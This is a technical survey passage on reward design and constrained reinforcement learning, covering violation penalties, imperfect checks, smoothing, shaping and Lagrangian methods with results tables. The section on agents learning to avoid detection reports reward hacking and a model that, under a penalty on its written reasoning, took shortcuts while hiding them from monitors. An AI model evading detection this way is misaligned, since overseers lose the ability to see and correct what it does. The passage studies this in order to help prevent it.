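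This kind of gate has a gap of exactly zero, since the best violation scores the same as the worst compliant attempt. For the warehouse robot, it corresponds to $M = 0$, where a violation cancels the credit for the shift's parcels but adds no further penalty. Moving can never score less than standing at the charger, so the gate doesn't push the robot into the inaction trap. But it allows more risk. A plan that delivers everything on shifts without a violation beats the careful plan, which delivers half, until it violates on 50% of shifts. At $M = 10$ the limit is 4.5%. The gate also scores an honest failure the same as a violation, so a group without a valid success produces no update.

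Woo and colleagues measured cheating by scoring models with and without the validity check. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which at least one of ten attempts was correct, first with the check and then without it. AutoTriton is another model that its developers trained with reinforcement learning. The two starting models had learned from examples written by two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS.

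| Model | Single operations | Combined operations |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 57 / 87 | 1 / 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 start, before gated training | 54 / 60 | 13 / 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 start, after | 78 / 81 | 23 / 77 |
| GPT-OSS start, before gated training | 64 / 73 | 13 / 25 |
| GPT-OSS start, after | 76 / 78 | 23 / 30 |

The gated training used only single operations, and on those the difference between the two scores shrank to 2 or 3 points, compared with 30 for AutoTriton. On combined operations, the difference stayed at 54 points for the model that started from DeepSeek-R1's examples and fell from 12 to 7 for the GPT-OSS version. The starting examples therefore mattered more than the gate on unfamiliar tasks.

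These results don't show whether a gate works better than a weighted penalty. AutoTriton differs from the other models in more than its reward, and Woo and colleagues varied the weights on correctness and speed but kept the gate in every version. Their best version rewarded the written plan for speed and the code for correctness, separately. It solved 78% of the single-operation tasks, compared with 65–75% when one reward covered the whole answer. Like Li and Shi's separate channels, this applies each signal to the part of the answer that earned it.

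### When the check makes mistakes

Shen's penalty relied on a complete log of requests. Many rules have no such record, and the validity check in *TritonRL* relies partly on a language model's judgement. Let $q$ now be the detection rate, the probability that the check flags a violating run, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a compliant one. If a flag costs $P$, the compliant plan has the higher expected score when

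$$R_C - fP > R_V - qP, \qquad \text{or} \qquad (q-f)\,P > R_V - R_C.$$

With a perfect check, $q = 1$ and $f = 0$, and this reduces to the earlier tie point. The robot's shortcut is worth 0.5 more than going round. If the check wrongly flags 5% of compliant shifts, the penalty must exceed 0.59 when the check catches 90% of violations and 1.11 when it catches 50%. If it catches only 5%, no penalty deters the violation, because violating and compliant shifts are equally likely to incur it. If it catches less than 5%, a larger penalty makes the violation more attractive.

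False alarms also put a ceiling on the penalty. A robot that stays at its charger gives the check nothing to flag, so compliant work beats idling only if $fP < R_C$. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the ceiling is 10. A penalty that satisfies both conditions exists only if

$$\frac{q}{f} > \frac{R_V}{R_C}.$$

For the robot, the check must flag violations more than twice as often as it flags compliant shifts. The ceiling can be much lower for an agent that takes many checked steps. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, a compliant run of 50 steps incurs half a penalty on average, while an agent that does nothing incurs none.

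A gate has no penalty that designers could raise to make up for poor detection. An undetected violation keeps its full reward, so compliance earns more on average only if $(1-f)R_C > (1-q)R_V$. With the same 5% false-alarm rate, the check would have to catch more than 52.5% of the robot's violations.

Li and Shi tested an imperfect check by having the model judge its own actions on simulated customer-service tasks. The self-judge caught every violation that the exact rules caught, and 94% of its flags were correct. Training with the self-judge resulted in 0.94 violations per episode and no task success, compared with 0.38 violations and 33% success with the exact rules. A frozen copy of the judge did no better, so Li and Shi attribute the poor results to the false flags.

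The inequality doesn't explain such a large difference. The 6% error is the share of flags that were wrong, whereas $f$ is the share of compliant actions that get a flag. If a fifth of all actions were violations, $f$ would be only about 1.6%, and the required penalty would barely change. The experiment also had only three runs. One complete success and two complete failures would give the same 33% success rate and standard deviation of 47 points.

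A clearer problem is that the self-judge detected obvious violations but missed almost all those that depended on earlier steps, such as overwriting a file without reading it first. Larger judges were no better at this. For such rules $q$ is close to zero, so raising the penalty can't help.

### When the agent learns to avoid detection

An agent can also change $q$ by changing how it breaks the rule. Suppose the robot has two shortcuts that each deliver every parcel. The check catches the first 90% of the time and the second 5% of the time, and it wrongly flags the compliant route 5% of the time. At a penalty of 5, the first shortcut has an expected score of −3.5, the second 0.75 and the compliant route 0.25. Training would therefore move the robot from the first shortcut to the second. Flagged violations would fall, which would look like success, but the robot would still be breaking the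 rule.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

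If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track the number of shortcuts taken, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it disclosed fell by only about 10%. Most of the drop in shortcut-related vocabulary would then come from the model saying less about the shortcuts it still disclosed.

In a comparable run where the scorer could not see the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, because shortcuts also became more common under an ordinary task reward in Shen's experiments. The run was small and not part of any production model.

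The penalty lowered the reward for writing about a shortcut, but taking the shortcut still raised the model's reward. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, because people who monitor the model rely on that text to see what it is doing.

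## Can the jump be smoothed without losing the priority?

Smoothing replaces the drop at a rule's boundary with a slope, so that a small change in behaviour causes only a small change in reward. The best policy under the smoothed reward may not be the best one under the original. Some violating outcomes may also receive at least as much reward as some compliant ones.

### A sigmoid at the edge of the walkway

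Suppose the warehouse robot's shortcut takes its wheels $x$ centimetres over the edge of the walkway, where a negative $x$ means that it passes outside. The shortcut delivers every parcel, so the original reward is 1 outside and $-M$ inside. A sigmoid gives a gradual change from one to the other:

$$R(x) = (1-\sigma) - M\sigma, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-c)}}.$$

The steepness is $k$, and $c$ is the position of the middle of the slope. Going round stays far from the edge and earns 0.5. The shortcut earns more than that whenever

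$$x < c - \frac{\ln(2M+1)}{k}.$$

| Middle of the slope | Steepness per cm | $M$ | Shortcut beats going round up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the edge | 1 | 10 | 3.0 cm outside |
| 5 cm inside | 1 | 10 | 2.0 cm inside |
| 5 cm inside | 10 | 10 | 4.7 cm inside |
| 0.5 cm inside | 10 | 10 | 0.2 cm inside |
| 5 cm inside | 1 | 100 | 0.3 cm outside |

With the slope centred on the edge, the penalty for any breach outweighs the gain, but the robot also avoids legal passages that come within 3 cm of the walkway. Moving the slope inwards makes those passages worth using again, but it also makes a 2 cm breach worthwhile. A steeper slope then makes deeper breaches worthwhile too, unless the designer also moves its middle towards the edge. Raising $M$ reduces the depth of worthwhile breaches only slowly, because that depth depends on the logarithm of $M$.

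A sigmoid can therefore preserve the optimum if its position and steepness suit the available routes, but it can't preserve the strict ordering when the robot can stop at any distance from the edge. With the slope centred on the edge and $M = 10$, a robot just outside with no deliveries scores −5, while one just inside with every parcel delivered scores −4.5. Any continuous penalty has this problem, including the sigmoid version of the driving reward from Veer and colleagues. A rule with a smallest possible breach, such as a limit on the number of requests, can avoid it if the penalty for the first excess request is larger than the total reward for the task.

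The sigmoid also flattens on both sides. The score falls by 2.75 points per centimetre at the edge but by only 0.0005 points per centimetre 10 cm inside, so a robot already deep in the walkway gets almost no guidance on how to leave.

### What happens as the slope gets steeper

An early theoretical result suggests that a steep enough slope can replace the jump without losing the priority. Levy and Ermon (2018), in *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators*, consider a task with deterministic movement and a reward of 1 for finishing inside a target region. They state that there is a sequence of smooth rewards whose optimal policies approach the original optimum in value.

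Each smooth reward in their proof equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 within a surrounding margin, which shrinks along the sequence. If no policy can reach the region, every policy is worth 0 and smoothing makes no difference. If some policy can reach it, the best policy under each smooth reward finishes in the region or its margin, so it finishes closer and closer to the region as the margin shrinks.

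Finishing close to the region still earns 0 under the original reward, so the proof also requires the smooth reward to be below 1 everywhere outside the region. The best policy then has to finish inside, however wide the margin is. This works because the task has no other reward that a near miss could earn, whereas the robot's parcels are such a reward. If the shortcut opens as soon as the wheels cross the edge, and the designer keeps the middle of the slope $5/k$ cm inside the edge, the best plan under the smoothed reward breaches slightly at every steepness, and that plan always earns −10 under the original reward.

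Levy and Ermon smoothed rewards because their method differentiates the reward through a learned model of the environment. On Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, their method reached an average score of −131 after 1,000 episodes, compared with −176 for a standard actor-critic method. The actor-critic method never differentiates the reward, so it had less to gain from smoothing, and it did about equally well with smoothed and original rewards.

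### Barriers that act before the limit

Designers can also smooth a limit on average behaviour. Let $g$ be the expected cost minus the limit, so that $g$ is negative while the policy complies. A logarithmic barrier subtracts the penalty $-\frac{1}{\tau}\ln(-g)$ from the objective. The penalty's slope is $1/(\tau|g|)$, which is small well inside the limit and grows as the policy approaches it, so the gradient pushes the policy back before it breaks the limit. However, the slope grows without bound near the limit, and the logarithm is undefined beyond it, so the barrier provides no gradient for a policy that starts out non-compliant.

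Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, fix this by replacing the last part of the curve with a straight line:

$$\varphi_\tau(g) = \begin{cases} -\frac{1}{\tau}\ln(-g) & g \le -\frac{1}{\tau^2},\\[2pt] \tau g - \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\frac{1}{\tau^2} + \frac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Both pieces have slope $\tau$ where they meet. The method, PCPO, also adds a bonus near the limit for actions that strongly affect the cost.

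The robot with a 1% limit on violations can mix a careful plan that delivers half the parcels with a fast plan that delivers 0.98 of them but violates on 2% of shifts. Each extra percentage point of violations lets it deliver another 0.24 of the parcels. With $\tau = 50$ and no exploration bonus, the best mixture violates on 0.92% of shifts and delivers 0.72 of the parcels, slightly less than the 0.74 available at the limit. The loss of 0.02 equals $1/\tau$, which matches the bound Yang and colleagues prove for one constraint before adding a term for the bonus. The barrier's curvature singles out this mixture as the best, which a fixed penalty could not do.

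At $\tau = 20$, however, the straight line is too shallow. The robot gains 24 points per unit of violation probability and loses only 20, so it switches entirely to the fast plan and exceeds the limit. The barrier still has a penalty threshold, above which the method approximates the best policy within the limit. The method doesn't preserve a strict ordering of outcomes, because the limit permits some violations.

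Yang and colleagues trained four simulated robots to walk or run under speed limits, and allowed half the cost that an unconstrained agent ran up. They compared PCPO with six other methods over six runs each. IPO uses an ordinary logarithmic barrier, and EPO uses an adaptive penalty. The table gives average return and then average cost:

| Robot (cost limit) | PCPO | IPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
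| Hopper (250) | 1,342 / 239 | 1,096 / 247 | 1,119 / 218 |
| Walker (333) | 3,572 / 313 | 3,138 / 344 | 2,672 / 318 |
| Ant (465) | 3,752 / 449 | 3,966 / 505 | 2,975 / 442 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747 / 432 | 3,835 / 476 | 2,680 / 429 |

Only PCPO and EPO kept their average cost within the limit on all four robots, and PCPO's returns were 20–40% higher than EPO's. IPO had higher returns on Ant and HalfCheetah, but it exceeded the cost limit on both. The comparison is good evidence for the complete method, but it doesn't separate the effect of the modified barrier from that of the exploration bonus. The limits were also generous, so the results don't show how well the method would work under a rule that allows almost no violations.

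### Rewarding a margin of safety

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a small bonus for staying inside the limit. If $x$ is the estimated cost minus the limit, their method, IP3O, subtracts $\eta$ times

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \ge 0,\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & x < 0.\end{cases}$$

The slope is 1 at the limit and falls to 0 further inside. The bonus never exceeds $\eta\alpha$, so the agent cannot earn an unlimited bonus by moving further from the limit.

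According to the paper's first theorem, the method keeps the constrained optimum if $\eta$ is at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier, which is the extra return per unit of extra cost at the limit. The multiplier is 24 for the robot, but doubling $\eta$ to 48 makes it worthwhile to stop short of the limit. The best mixture violates on 0.93% of shifts and delivers 0.72 with $\alpha = 0.001$, but violates on 0.31% and delivers only 0.57 with $\alpha = 0.01$. This contradicts the theorem, which would be correct if the penalty were zero everywhere inside the limit. The paper's second theorem is a better guide because it allows for a loss that grows with $\eta$ and $\alpha$. IP3O therefore preserves neither the exact optimum nor a strict ordering, although a small $\alpha$ keeps the loss small.

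Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on running robots with speed limits, navigation around hazards, and a third set of tasks that included circling near a boundary. The cost limit was 25 throughout, much tighter relative to the task than the PCPO limits for the same kinds of running robot. The baselines were eight constrained methods and ordinary PPO. IP3O had the fewest violations overall on the first and third sets, and slightly more than the best method on navigation. On Ant and HalfCheetah, two baselines earned more reward but did not reliably stay within the limit.

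The researchers used an $\alpha$ of 0.5 for the running set, 0.1 for the navigation set and 1 for the third. In a separate test on two running robots, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations, 0.5 gave the best compliance, and larger values added little. A designer still has to choose how much reward to give up for a safety margin, and the choice depends on the task.

### Hints that leave the ordering intact

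Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance without changing the best policy. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns each state a number called its potential, $\Phi(s)$. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

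$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't affect where it starts. For endless tasks with discounting and a bounded potential, the final term shrinks to zero.

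Every policy's expected return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, which preserves the optimum and the ranking of all other policies. Episodes from that start also keep their order, and the gap stays the same size. Suppose the robot's potential is −2 in a strip next to the walkway and 0 elsewhere. With no discounting, it loses 2 points on entering the strip and gets them back on leaving. This gives the robot an early warning without changing its total reward for a legal trip through the strip. If the designer forgot to set the potential to 0 at the end of the shift, a robot that finished in the strip would lose the 2 points permanently.

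Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the task. For example, if the robot gained 0.01 for every metre it moved towards the next parcel and lost nothing for moving away, it could collect points forever by driving back and forth. A potential prevents this because the robot loses as much by moving away as it gained by moving closer.

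*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that adding potential-based rewards gives a learner the same updates as starting its value estimates higher by $\Phi$. These rewards thus work like prior knowledge of which states are good. They can speed up learning, but they can't correct a penalty that is too small. The jump in the reward itself remains, but potential-based rewards can reduce the jump that a critic has to fit. The critic learns the original value minus the potential, which varies less if the potential already drops at the walkway.

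### Multiplying lower priorities by higher ones

Potentials can also carry information about priorities. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, divide a task's requirements into safety, target and comfort. Each requirement $\varphi$ gets a score $r_\varphi(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the potential is

$$\Psi(s) = \sum_{\varphi}\Big(\prod_{\varphi'\text{ above }\varphi} r_{\varphi'}(s)\Big)\,r_\varphi(s).$$

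Safety scores are either 0 or 1, while the others can vary continuously. If the robot is outside the walkway, has finished 60% of its deliveries and scores 0.5 for smooth driving, its potential is $1 + 0.6 + 0.6\times0.5 = 1.9$. If it enters the walkway, the first term becomes 0 and so do the other two, so smooth driving can never compensate for a safety violation.

The priority between the lower ranks is less strict. A robot that has finished half its deliveries with perfect comfort has a potential of 2, the same as one that has finished all of them with no comfort. With two or more comfort requirements, the half-finished robot would have the higher potential.

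The method, HPRS, adds $\Psi(s')-\Psi(s)$ to a basic reward of 1 for each step that reaches the target. A safety violation ends the episode without a further penalty. In theory, the shaping preserves the optimum of this basic reward. But the basic reward isn't penalty-dominated, because an agent that crashes early scores 0, the same as one that does nothing.

The guarantee also assumes no discounting and requires a potential of 0 at the end, which the published formula doesn't specify. The 2025 journal version, *HPRS*, lists a discount factor of 0.99 for its SAC runs. With that discount, the undiscounted formula leaves an extra reward of $0.01\,\Psi(s')$ at every step, which can change the best policy. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) uses the correct discounted form, $\gamma\Psi(s')-\Psi(s)$, and takes safety out of the potential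 and gives it a separate cost limit.

The journal version compares HPRS with each environment's hand-designed reward, two weighted sums of the requirements and two rewards derived from temporal logic. The researchers evaluated ten trained agents per task on 50 episodes each. The table shows how often the agents both stayed safe and reached the target:

| Task | Hand-designed | Better weighted sum | HPRS |
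|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with obstacle | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| Lunar lander with obstacle | 72% | 91% | 91% |
| Two-legged walker | 99% | 43% | 96% |
| Walker on rough ground | 29% | 3% | 85% |
| Driving a lap | 74% | 75% | 73% |
| Following a car | 97% | 81% | 99% |
| Four-legged robot | 96% | 73% | 90% |
| Humanoid | 99% | 0% | 74% |

HPRS was the most consistent automatic method. Weighted sums did well on the simpler tasks but failed on rough ground and with the humanoid, and agents trained with the logic-based rewards rarely reached the target safely. HPRS still left violations in up to 15% of episodes, and on the humanoid it fell well short of the hand-designed reward.

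With the comfort requirements, the walker kept its body nearly level 80% of the time, up from 33%. The car in the lap task stayed below its maximum speed 99% of the time, up from 36%, but above its minimum speed only 48% of the time, down from 89%. If the shaping had left the optimum unchanged and training had reached it, comfort could only have affected the choice between policies that were equally good at reaching the target. The extra per-step reward and training that stopped short of the optimum may each explain part of these changes.

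### Graded penalties for long answers

Language-model training often limits answer length. Cutting off an overlong answer and marking it wrong creates a jump in reward, and it can punish sound reasoning that was nearly finished. *DAPO*, a training method that Yu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the jump with a ramp. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns −1. The length penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then grows steadily to 1 point at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops.

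Within the ramp, each extra token lowers the reward by 1/4,096. Raising the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point adds 0.02 to the expected reward, which justifies up to about 82 more tokens. A correct answer at 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, far above a short wrong answer. The ramp therefore does not keep the strict ordering of a reward that puts length first, and it can change which policy is optimal. This suits the ramp's purpose, because a slightly long correct answer does little harm. In the paper's step-by-step comparison, adding the ramp raised accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 38% to 41%.

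### Ending the episode with a probability

Another approach turns the size of a breach into a chance of losing future reward. In *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) give each breach a termination probability

$$\delta = p_{\max}\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{breach}}{\text{recent largest breach}}\right).$$

The learning algorithm multiplies the value of everything that follows by $1-\delta$, so the simulation doesn't have to stop. Larger breaches remove more of the future reward, up to all of it. The researchers used this method to train a four-legged robot to cross difficult terrain within limits on its joints and movements.

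The expected loss from a breach depends on how much reward remains. Suppose the warehouse robot earns its points as it delivers, and a breach with $\delta = 0.1$ lets it deliver an extra 2% of the parcels, worth 0.02 points. The expected loss is 0.05 points when half the parcels remain, but it falls below the gain once under a fifth remain. Even with $\delta = 1$, a robot that delivers 90% of its parcels and then enters the walkway keeps 0.9 points, more than an idle robot earns. Termination therefore doesn't preserve the strict ordering, and it preserves a compliant optimum only if the expected loss from a breach always exceeds the gain. Future rewards must also be positive, because an agent that expects to lose points benefits from ending the episode early.

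### Raising or removing the penalty during training

A schedule changes the penalty gradually during training. If training ends with the full jump in place, the final reward has the original optimum and ordering, though training may still fail to find that optimum.

The penalty can rise as the robot improves, as long as working still beats staying at the charger:

| Stage of training | Parcels delivered | Violation rate | Largest workable $M$ |
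|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2% | 30% | 0.05 |
| Intermediate | 50% | 5% | 9.5 |
| Skilled | 100% | 1% | 99 |

A schedule based on the measured violation rate would be safer than one based on a fixed number of updates, which could impose the full penalty on a slow learner too early. The main danger is keeping the penalty below the threshold for too long. This can teach the robot to violate, and such habits are hard to remove, as Shen found with language models. Leahy and colleagues could safely add their penalties late because they worked in simulation, where early violations harmed nobody.

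A designer can instead sharpen a sigmoid or increase a barrier's $\tau$ during training, so that the slope is gentle at first and steeper later. If the final steepness is finite, some small breaches still increase the agent's total reward, as with a fixed slope.

Removing guidance that was only a hint is harmless because the original reward remains, but removing the violation penalty makes the shortcut the best plan again. A compliant policy might not change for a while, since it rarely tries the shortcut. Whenever it does try the shortcut and earns more than usual, though, training makes the shortcut more likely.

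## Do constrained methods train more stably than a fixed penalty?

A constrained method sets a limit on violations and adjusts the penalty during training, rather than using a fixed one. A limit is usually easier for a designer to specify than a penalty, but it doesn't make training more stable. With the simplest constrained method, violations overshoot the limit and then oscillate around it, and much of the later research is about stopping these oscillations.

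### From a limit to a price

A constrained MDP gives each step a cost as well as a reward. If $J(\pi)$ is a policy's expected return and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

For the warehouse robot, let a shift with a violation cost 1 and any other shift 0. Then $J_C$ is the violation rate, and $d$ is the 1% limit. The usual approach moves the limit into the objective, which becomes the Lagrangian:

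$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Training improves the policy on $L$ and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda (J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the robot uses its fast plan on a share $w$ of shifts and its careful plan on the rest. The fast plan violates on 2% of shifts and delivers 0.98. The slope of $L$ with respect to $w$ is $0.48 - 0.02\lambda$, so training raises $w$ while $\lambda$ is below 24. With a learning rate of 5, each update changes $w$ by $0.1\,(24-\lambda)$. The multiplier rises by 10 for each percentage point that the violation rate is over the limit and falls by 10 for each point under it. Training starts at $\lambda = 10$ and $w = 1$.

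The first update raises $\lambda$ to 20, which is still below 24, so the robot changes nothing and stays over the limit. The second update raises $\lambda$ to 30, and the fast plan's share falls to 40%. The robot is now under the limit, but the third update lowers $\lambda$ only to 28, which is still too high, and the robot stops using the fast plan entirely.

| Update | Multiplier | Shifts on the fast plan | Violation rate | Parcels delivered |
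|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 30 | 40% | 0.8% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 28 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 18 | 60% | 1.2% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.98 |
| 6 | 30 | 40% | 0.8% | 0.69 |

From the second update on, the same four policies repeat forever. Averaged over the cycle, the robot violates on exactly 1% of shifts and delivers 74% of its parcels, the most it can deliver under the limit. But two of the four policies break the limit, and which policy the designer gets depends on when training stops. A lower learning rate for the multiplier slows the swings and lengthens the delay, but the swings don't die out.

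The example also assumes that the violation rate is known. If the robot has to estimate it from a small batch of shifts, the noise from rare violations will keep the multiplier moving even if the policy is already right.

### A limit on the average is not a ban

A 1% limit permits one violating shift in a hundred. When costs can vary in size, a limit on the average also permits a few very bad episodes as long as the others have low costs. In *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car drives to goals past hazards. With one type of multiplier, the average cost per episode was 13.7, but the highest-cost tenth of episodes had costs of at least 48, and the highest-cost hundredth at least 83.

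A limit of zero forbids every violation, because costs can't be negative and so can't cancel out. It also means that the excess $J_C - 0$ is never negative, so the multiplier $\lambda$ can rise but never fall. The method becomes a penalty that keeps growing until violations stop, with the noise and the risk of inaction that large penalties bring.

### Three early attempts to steady the multiplier

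*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) uses different learning rates for the critic, the policy and the penalty multiplier $\lambda$. At each step, the agent's reward is $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost of that step. The critic learns the value of this penalised reward fastest, the policy changes more slowly, and the multiplier changes slowest, using measured costs instead of the critic's predictions. The method, RCPO, converges to a compliant policy if every local minimum of the expected discounted cost is compliant. In the paper's robot experiments, the multiplier starts at zero, which should help the agent avoid the inaction trap.

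They tested this on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%, against fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table compares RCPO with the fixed weight that earned the most while staying under the limit:

| Robot | Best compliant fixed weight | Its torque / reward | RCPO's torque / reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 2.4% / 12 | 24.0% / 73 |
| Walker | 0 | 24.6% / 3,364 | 25.2% / 592 |
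| Hopper | 0.1 | 15.7% / 866 | 26.0% / 1,139 |
| Humanoid | none | – | 24.3% / 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 13.9% / −0.4 | 26.7% / 1,547 |
| Ant | 0.1 | 16.6% / 1,012 | 15.2% / 1,032 |

RCPO did clearly better on Swimmer and Humanoid and about the same on Ant. On the other three robots it finished slightly over the limit. The walker needed no penalty, and RCPO reduced its reward by more than four-fifths. The comparison also puts fixed penalties at a disadvantage, because the experiments tested no weight between 0.00001 and 0.1. HalfCheetah's torque fell from 40.8% to 13.9% between those two weights, so a weight between them might have met the limit and kept much more of the reward. Still, no weight suited all six robots, and Tessler and colleagues cite the work on CPO, described next, for the same difficulty.

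Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, control each policy update directly. Their method, CPO, estimates how a small change would affect return and cost. It then picks the change that gains the most return while keeping the predicted cost under the limit and the new policy close to the old one. If no such change exists, it takes a step that only reduces cost. The guarantee is that after each update

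$$J_C \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ caps the distance between the two policies, measured by KL divergence, and $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted excess is 1,400 times $\epsilon$. An $\epsilon$ of only 0.01 would allow 14 points over a limit that is often 25, so the guarantee is weak in practice. It also assumes exact estimates and a step that solves the update problem exactly, which neural networks don't provide.

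Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the swings with control theory. The ordinary update is a form of integral control because it adds up past excesses, and a badly tuned integral controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. Curvature in the objective can damp the swings, but the robot example has none because its return and violation rate are both linear in $w$. Stooke and colleagues turn the update into a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller by adding a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is rising.

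For the warehouse robot, the proportional term is enough. Adding 2.5 to the multiplier for each percentage point by which the violation rate currently exceeds the limit brings the rate to within 0.1 points of the limit by the eighth update and keeps it there. Stooke and colleagues reported that a PID multiplier gave the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. Later comparisons were less favourable, and *Saute RL* found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning.

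### Exact penalties

The multiplier has to keep moving partly because no fixed price picks out the best mixture of plans. An exact penalty solves this by charging only for the excess over the limit:

$$J(\pi) - \sigma\,\max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

With any $\sigma$ above 24, the robot's only best choice is to split its shifts evenly between the two plans, which puts it exactly at the limit. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the general condition: the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one if $\sigma$ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. (It should strictly exceed it. At exactly 24, the robot could also use the fast plan on every shift and score the same.)

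The kink at the limit makes this possible. With a quadratic penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}\max(0, J_C - d)^2$, the kind that Wolf and colleagues tested over a range of weights, a small breach always gains more reward than it loses to the penalty. The robot would exceed its limit by $24/\rho$, which is 0.1 percentage points at $\rho = 24{,}000$ and 0.01 at $\rho = 240{,}000$. The excess approaches zero only as $\rho$ goes to infinity.

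The kink also makes training harder. At $\sigma = 30$, the slope of the robot's objective is +0.48 just below the limit and −0.12 just above it. Neither slope shrinks as the policy approaches the limit, so updates with a fixed learning rate keep stepping across it. A larger $\sigma$ makes each step back from above the limit larger.

P3O (Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization) adds an exact penalty to PPO. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, object that it needs large coefficients, which magnify errors in the estimated gradient. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that explicit penalties produce policies that are suboptimal for the original constrained problem. This is true of smooth penalties with finite weights. An exact penalty above the threshold has the same optimum as the constrained problem, so in that case the claim can only apply to approximate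 training.

### Two methods from 2026

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, shortens the delay. While the policy is over the limit by $g$, it uses an effective multiplier of

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},$$

where $\nabla g$ is the gradient of the excess with respect to the policy's parameters and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly to correct. The correction is large where cost responds weakly to the parameters and small where it responds strongly. At the start of the robot example, with $\lambda = 10$ and a violation rate of 2%, it adds 21 at $\alpha = 0.85$. The total passes 24 immediately, so the robot starts to use the fast plan less without waiting for $\lambda$ to grow. The correction disappears once the policy complies, so it doesn't change which compliant policies count as solutions.

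Belouadah and colleagues trained CSPO and 11 other methods on five running or swimming robots with speed limits and four navigation tasks with hazards. Each method had five runs per task and an average cost limit of 25. The table shows final return and cost for CSPO, an ordinary multiplier and a PID multiplier, all built on PPO:

| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
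| Ant | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 | 2,008 / 15.5 |
| Hopper | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 64 / 30.5 | 67 / 24.7 | 91 / 4.8 |
| CarButton | 0.5 / 25.8 | −1.4 / 32.7 | 0.7 / 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
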